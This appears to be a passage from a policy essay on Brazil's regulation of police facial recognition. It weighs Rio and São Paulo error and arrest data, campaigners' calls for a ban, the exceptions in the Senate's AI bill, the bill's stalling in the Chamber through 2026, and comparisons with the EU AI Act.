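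| System error or missing image | 58 | 4% |
| Officers found the person but election law prevented the arrest | 8 | 1% |

The 8% false-positive rate is too favorable, because no one knows how many of the 753 missed people really were fugitives. Officers stopped 501 people. Of these, 106 (21%) were the wrong person and another 139 (28%) had no warrant, so almost half of the stops were unjustified. That is far better than the Welsh result, although the two are not directly comparable if Rio's operators had already screened out some bad matches.

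In the 139 cases without a warrant, the software may well have matched the right person to an out-of-date police record. If so, more accurate software would not have prevented those stops. The coalition was right to worry about police databases as well as algorithms, although the likely fault here is poor record-keeping, which the police could correct without giving up the cameras.

### Arrests, crime and the spread of the cameras

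The main police argument for facial recognition is that it helps catch fugitives. In central Rio, police made 699 arrests on warrants in 2024, the most since at least 2012, and facial recognition led to 248 of them. A court had already ordered these arrests, so the results are harder to dismiss than those of a system that predicts who might commit a crime.

It is uncertain how many of the 248 arrests would have happened without the cameras. Excluding them, the total was 451, compared with an average of 603 a year between 2016 and 2019. Officers may have used the cameras to catch some people they would otherwise have caught in ordinary stops. But arrests had fallen during the pandemic, so the cameras may have made up for a real decline.

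São Paulo's numbers are larger. In October 2026, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* credited the city's network of 50,000 cameras with returning 3,629 fugitives to prison and helping police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act. The arrest figure is poor evidence for facial recognition, because an operator who sees a robbery on a screen can send a patrol without knowing the robber's name. A ban on face matching could therefore leave many of those arrests unaffected.

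Arrests also don't show that facial recognition makes people safer. In September 2025, CESeC's coordinator, Nunes, told a Chamber committee that a study of Smart Sampa had found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators (*Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*). The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places with a policy to the change over the same period in places without it, to help separate the policy's effect from general trends. Smart Sampa costs 10 million reais a month. In Bahia, a researcher from CESeC's monitoring project said that street robbery and attacks on life had not changed significantly between 2019 and 2022 (Expresso Carioca, *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*). This is weaker evidence, because those years include the pandemic.

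"No significant change" does not rule out a small effect, and a victim benefits when an attacker is imprisoned after years on the run, even if the robbery rate stays the same. Still, cities advertise the cameras as making streets safer, and there is little evidence that they do. CESeC supports a ban and also produces much of the data on the technology's spread and on crime, so an evaluation by researchers with no position on the ban would be valuable.

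The technology has spread anyway. CESeC had counted about 200 public security projects using it by December 2023 (Brasil de Fato, 2023). The count was 376 in April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), and Nunes gave 442 that September, with 87 million people potentially under watch. A 2019 justice ministry ordinance has helped by letting states spend federal public security funds on facial recognition. In June 2026, São Paulo launched a helicopter with a facial recognition camera to be connected to Smart Sampa (Farias, *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial*, 2026).

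São Paulo's city government has become more open than most of the agencies in LAPIN's 2024 study. It now publishes a running count of arrests and has issued two transparency reports. Critics still want to know how its facial recognition system treats different groups. Miguel (2026) called the system a black box in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* and wrote that no one could tell whether it reproduced racist policing.

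### Why campaigners reject a moratorium

A moratorium would suspend the technology until developers and lawmakers had fixed its problems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022) argues that the main problem cannot be fixed, because constant and indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights even when the software makes no errors. It adds that training the software to recognise black or transgender people more reliably would make them easier to track, and that a government could use the same cameras to persecute opponents.

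They also warned that the data could leak, exposing the whole population. Unlike a stolen password, a face can't be replaced. Bolina (2026), in *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP*, has since reported two leaks of Smart Sampa data.

This is the coalition's best argument, because it doesn't depend on error rates that may improve. But it has a drawback that the letter barely addresses. The signatories wrote that even proven benefits would not justify restricting the privacy of everyone who passes a camera. Under a ban, some fugitives whom the cameras would have found would stay free. Someone who thinks this drawback is too serious could reasonably prefer Article 15, which requires a judge's authorization and allows facial recognition only for a short list of purposes.

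The surveillance argument is also narrower than the ban, since it applies to cameras that scan everyone in a street but much less to a detective who runs one image from a robbery through a database. To justify banning that kind of search, the coalition has to rely on the danger of error, and Moreira's guide includes a serious example. In 2021 police in Piauí seized José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, at his home and took him to the Federal District, where the police identification institute had used facial recognition to match him with a credit card fraudster. He spent three days in custody before the police admitted the mistake. A ban would have prevented this, but a rule requiring officers to find independent evidence before arresting someone based on a match might have prevented it too.

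## The AI bill since the Senate vote of December 2024

In an open letter in July 2024, the coalition asked Congress to pass PL 2338/2023 quickly but to change the part it liked least. According to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, the coalition called the bill a good guide for regulating AI and asked senators to add a ban on facial recognition in public security and criminal justice. It cited racial discrimination, mistaken identity and the effect on protest. In the latest case of mistaken identity, police in Sergipe had detained a man at a stadium that April after a false match.

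The same article mentions that authorities used facial recognition to identify people who stormed federal buildings in Brasília in January 2023. This is a harder case for the coalition, because its proposed ban covered recorded images as well as live ones and would have prohibited this use.

In the letter, the coalition also accused technology companies of delaying the vote with last-minute amendments and with trips and private events for senators. At a new round of hearings, company representatives had argued that the bill would hold back innovation and cost start-ups too much. The coalition was too quick to call this argument fallacious, because an impact assessment is a bigger burden for a firm of five people than for a bank. The better answer is to give small firms lighter duties.

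### What the Senate accepted and refused

Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, rewrote it several times that year. A Senate committee approved his final version unanimously on 5 December, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) analysed the committee's version. They work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that had helped the jurists with their draft and wanted the bill to pass.

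The table compares that version with what the coalition and Picolo had requested.

| Request | Text of December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on police facial recognition, live and recorded | Ban on live identification in public spaces, with four exceptions | Mostly refused |
| Ban on predicting who will offend | Ban on using people's traits or past behaviour to predict crime, but some profiling is listed as high-risk | Partly adopted |
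| Ban on emotion recognition | Allowed as a high-risk use | Refused |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Ban | Adopted |
| Strong rights whatever the system's risk | Some rights for everyone, others only for people affected by high-risk systems | Weakened |
| Independent regulator, coordinating the sector authorities | A network of existing regulators, coordinated by the ANPD | Partly adopted |
| A role for workers in software that manages them | Gomes removed their part in impact assessments | Refused |
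| Disclosure of energy and water use | Environmental protection as a principle | Weakened |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content, as an idea to consider | A required identifier, as far as technology allows | Adopted |

Outside policing, the largest loss was in individual rights. Everyone kept the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but only people affected by high-risk systems could now demand an explanation, contest a decision or ask for human review. This largely met Mattiuzzo's 2023 objection that the bill gave people the same rights against a music app as against a bank. It also made the list of high-risk systems much more important.

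That matters for the woman whom the bank mistook for a debtor. The 2023 bill listed credit rating as high-risk. Zanatta and Rielli's account of the December list does not include it, and the closest entry is access to essential public and private services. If a court decided that a home loan was not an essential service, she would have no right to an explanation under the AI law. She could still use the LGPD, which lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including those about credit. Even for high-risk systems, a "reasonable" period replaced the fifteen-day deadline, and a company could withhold part of an explanation to protect trade secrets.

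The text also made the preliminary risk assessment optional. A company that skips it has no record of why it treated its product as low-risk, but a regulator cannot penalize the company for skipping it.

Employers had more influence than unions on the final text. On 28 November, at the request of the national confederation of industry, Gomes removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. But he rejected Senator Marcos Rogério's amendments to remove the copyright rules, as well as the remaining labour provisions, which Rogério considered excessive bureaucracy.

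The ban on autonomous weapons was a clearer success. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and several allies complained to the Senate that the draft was "surprisingly permissive" about such weapons. By December the text prohibited them. The timing suggests that the complaint helped but doesn't prove it.

The ban on crime prediction covers judging people by their personality or past behaviour to estimate whether they will offend. But the high-risk list allows administrative authorities to predict violations "based on individual profiling" and police to search large data sets for behavioural profiles. A police force could argue that its software falls under one of those entries rather than the ban. The ban also does not mention software that forecasts where crime will happen without rating individuals.

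When Gomes presented his text, he cited the support of the coalition, the banks' federation and São Paulo's industry federation. The coalition had decided that an imperfect law was better than none. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that Paula Guedes, a member of the coalition's AI working group, stressed that passing the bill was urgent.

### The facial recognition clause

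Article 13, item VII of the Senate's text prohibits "real-time, remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces", in Zanatta and Rielli's English version. It then allows it in four situations:

- "during criminal investigations or proceedings, with prior and motivated judicial authorization", if there is reasonable evidence that the person took part in a crime, no other way to get the proof, and the offence is not a minor one
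- "to locate victims of crimes, missing persons", or where there are "grave and imminent threats to life or physical integrity"
- "during flagrant crimes punishable by imprisonment of more than two years", with immediate notice to a judge
- for "recapturing escaped defendants, executing arrest warrants, and enforcing judicially ordered restrictive measures"

The last exception, for executing arrest warrants, removes most of the ban's effect, because that is what the cameras in central Rio are for and how São Paulo finds fugitives. Although a judge has ordered each arrest, no one needs a judge's permission to scan the crowd. Under the original Article 15, such scanning would have stayed illegal until Congress passed a separate law, so on this subject the Senate moved away from the coalition's position.

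The text requires the permitted uses to be proportionate and strictly necessary, comply with the LGPD and be subject to judicial oversight. The responsible authority must also review what the software infers. These conditions could help someone challenge an arrest in court, but they would be less useful for finding out how often a system is wrong, because they do not clearly require the police to test it or publish its errors.

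The coalition's strategy may have made that gap harder to close. In 2023 it objected to listing police facial recognition as high-risk, because that would mean accepting its use. The Senate instead prohibited it with exceptions, so the uses allowed under those exceptions are not on the high-risk list and are not subject to that list's detailed duties on testing and record-keeping.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

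The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, three months after the vote, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber set up a special committee in April, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur. Canziani had been the rapporteur of PL 21/2020, which imposed no specific obligations, so the coalition had some reason to worry about her appointment, although the chair does not write the committee's text.

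The committee also worked more slowly than the Chamber had in 2021. *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) scheduled public hearings from June to September 2025 and grouped speakers to give each panel a range of views. The first hearing was to cover definitions of AI and the pros and cons of different models of regulation, so the committee was reopening the Senate's decision about what kind of law Brazil should have.

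In November 2025 Ribeiro called the Senate's text "too restrictive" on facial recognition. He argued that Congress could not limit the technology this way without affecting essential sectors such as public security. This summary comes from his opponents, in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), and omits any examples he gave.

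There is a reasonable case for his view. Police with a clear image of a murder suspect, but no name or warrant, would need a judge's permission to look for him with live cameras, and would have to show that they could not get the evidence another way. The suspect may leave the city while police do this. Defence lawyers could also contest arrests by arguing that a scan was not strictly necessary. A police chief might then switch off a system that had been finding people wanted by the courts.

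The coalition and its allies replied in December that the exceptions already covered every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing. If they were right, the Senate's clause would hardly have hindered the police, and Ribeiro had little reason to loosen it. They also complained of a "regulatory vacuum", because no governance structure in the bill covered the exceptions. "Vacuum" is an overstatement, given the conditions on necessity and human review, but the lack of detailed duties is a defect.

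They also said that newly opened companies with no evident expertise had won contracts worth millions of reais in Goiás, and that Bahia had spent 600 million reais since 2019. Bahia reported 1,750 arrests over six years, so it spent about 340,000 reais per arrest if all the money went on facial recognition. They added that the state could have to compensate people the police wrongly arrest, because Brazil's Constitution makes public bodies liable for harm their agents cause.

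The reply included new examples of mistakes. In April 2025, police in São Paulo held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after a camera in a health clinic matched him with a wanted rapist. In Sergipe, facial recognition misidentified the same woman twice at one event. These cases show how much harm a false match can do, but the signatories also used them to claim that errors were systematic and fell mainly on black people, which a handful of incidents can't establish.

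Their requests had also changed since the July 2024 letter, which called for a ban. The December 2025 reply asked Ribeiro to create "control mechanisms and limitations", and said that impact assessments, independent studies and public consultation should come before any facial recognition policy. The coalition still considered the technology unconstitutional, and the campaign for a total ban also signed the reply. But because the rapporteur wanted looser rules, defending and tightening the existing ones was more realistic than seeking a ban.

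### Delays in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

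The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026), and was still stalled on 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blamed a well-organised group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms, who had been holding up both the AI bill and a competition bill for digital markets. Nikolas Ferreira, one of its most active members, said the competition bill would open the way to censorship. The Chamber then passed the competition bill (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*), so the group could not block everything. The AI bill also had other problems, including Ribeiro's unfinished report.

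As of early December 2026, PL 2338/2023 has passed the Senate but not the Chamber, so it is not law. A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber normally shelves unfinished bills at the end of a term, but its rules exempt bills that came from the Senate, so this one should survive.

Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) has asked for adequate time between the publication of Ribeiro's text and the final vote. LAPIN has good reason to want the same, because deputies had little time to read its note in 2021.

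A narrower bill, PL 1828/2023, has moved ahead of the AI bill. It would allow facial recognition cameras in streets, public buildings, stations and trains. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, the version before deputies in July 2026 required human intervention and prohibited "mass surveillance". A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, have a time limit and be open to audit. The Chamber sent the bill to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September and had not yet referred it to a committee (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023)).

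For the coalition, this bill may be the more urgent threat because it would give the cameras a clear basis in federal law even without agreement on the rest of AI regulation. Its effect depends largely on what "mass surveillance" means. If the term covers scanning everyone who passes, the bill forbids the usual way of using the cameras it allows. If it covers only keeping everyone's data or tracking their movements, most existing systems could probably continue.

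### The rules that apply meanwhile

Without a statute, the most specific federal rules on police use are in the justice ministry's Ordinance 961/2025, of June 2025. The ordinance covers federal forces, as well as state and local forces when they use federal security funds, which once helped the technology spread. It restricts live biometric identification in public spaces to a list of situations much like the one the Senate approved. But a city that pays for its own cameras can avoid these rules, and a future minister can revoke the ordinance without Congress's approval.

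Data protection law is stronger outside policing. In Paraná, where state schools used facial recognition to take attendance, the ANPD ordered a halt to the processing of pupils' biometric data without needing an AI law. The LGPD treats such data as sensitive and requires anyone handling children's data to act in the children's best interest. Schools can also take attendance by calling names, so it is hard to argue that they need a database of faces.

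The ANPD could not simply do the same to a police force, because the LGPD has an exemption for public security. In its December reply, the coalition argued that this exemption is narrower than police forces assume. The law's principles of purpose, necessity and accountability still apply, a view the ANPD took in a 2023 technical note. Police must also report to the ANPD when private companies take part in the processing. These are useful grounds for asking questions about a contract, but a weaker basis for switching off a city's cameras than the rules that protected the pupils.

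### Europe and the charge of copying it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also prohibits live facial recognition by police in public spaces, with exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass its own law allowing this, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

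Brazil's Senate text is much looser than the EU's rules. It does not limit live searches for people wanted on a warrant to a list of serious crimes, so police could use live cameras to find someone who owes child support, which the EU rules would not allow. The EU also treats police searches of recorded images as high-risk and requires authorisation for them, while the Brazilian ban covers only live identification. The coalition's demand to ban both live identification and searches of recorded images goes further than either text.

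Brazil's wording on predictive policing is stricter in one respect. The EU bans predictions about a person's future crimes if they rest *solely* on profiling or personality traits, and allows software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. The Brazilian ban, as Zanatta and Rielli give it, does not include the word "solely", but the high-risk list may undo this difference. The EU is stricter on emotion recognition, since it bans most uses at work and in schools.

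LAPIN has treated European law as a starting point, and in 2022 it told legislators that the EU draft's level of precaution would be enough. Picolo's 2023 requests on natural resources, platform work and Indigenous languages were more specific to Brazil. The EU Act sets no limits on the resources AI consumes, and it entitles workers to be told about high-risk systems but not to help design them.

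The coalition's texts also make a wider case for rules suited to the Global South. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), the August note that Picolo co-wrote, warned that AI could reinforce "racist and colonial" perspectives unless developers built in diversity from the design stage. The December 2025 reply added an argument about sovereignty. A Brazilian police force that buys a foreign system may come to depend on a foreign company that also holds data on millions of Brazilian faces. This argument supports control over suppliers and data more than it supports a ban, because a Brazilian company could run the same cameras.

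Critics object that Brazil is importing a law written for richer countries with stronger regulators. They have a point about its structure, since the jurists could consult the European draft and the bill's risk categories closely resemble it. The EU has since postponed many of its own duties for high-risk systems, which is a reason for caution about adopting similar duties on the assumption that they work.

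But Brazil did not copy all of the European rules. The Senate's text relies heavily on existing sector regulators and would make AI developers pay the owners of works they use, as *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explains. The objection to copying is weakest on police cameras, where the Senate wrote exceptions to fit what Brazilian police were already doing. A closer copy of the European rules would have given LAPIN more of what it wanted.
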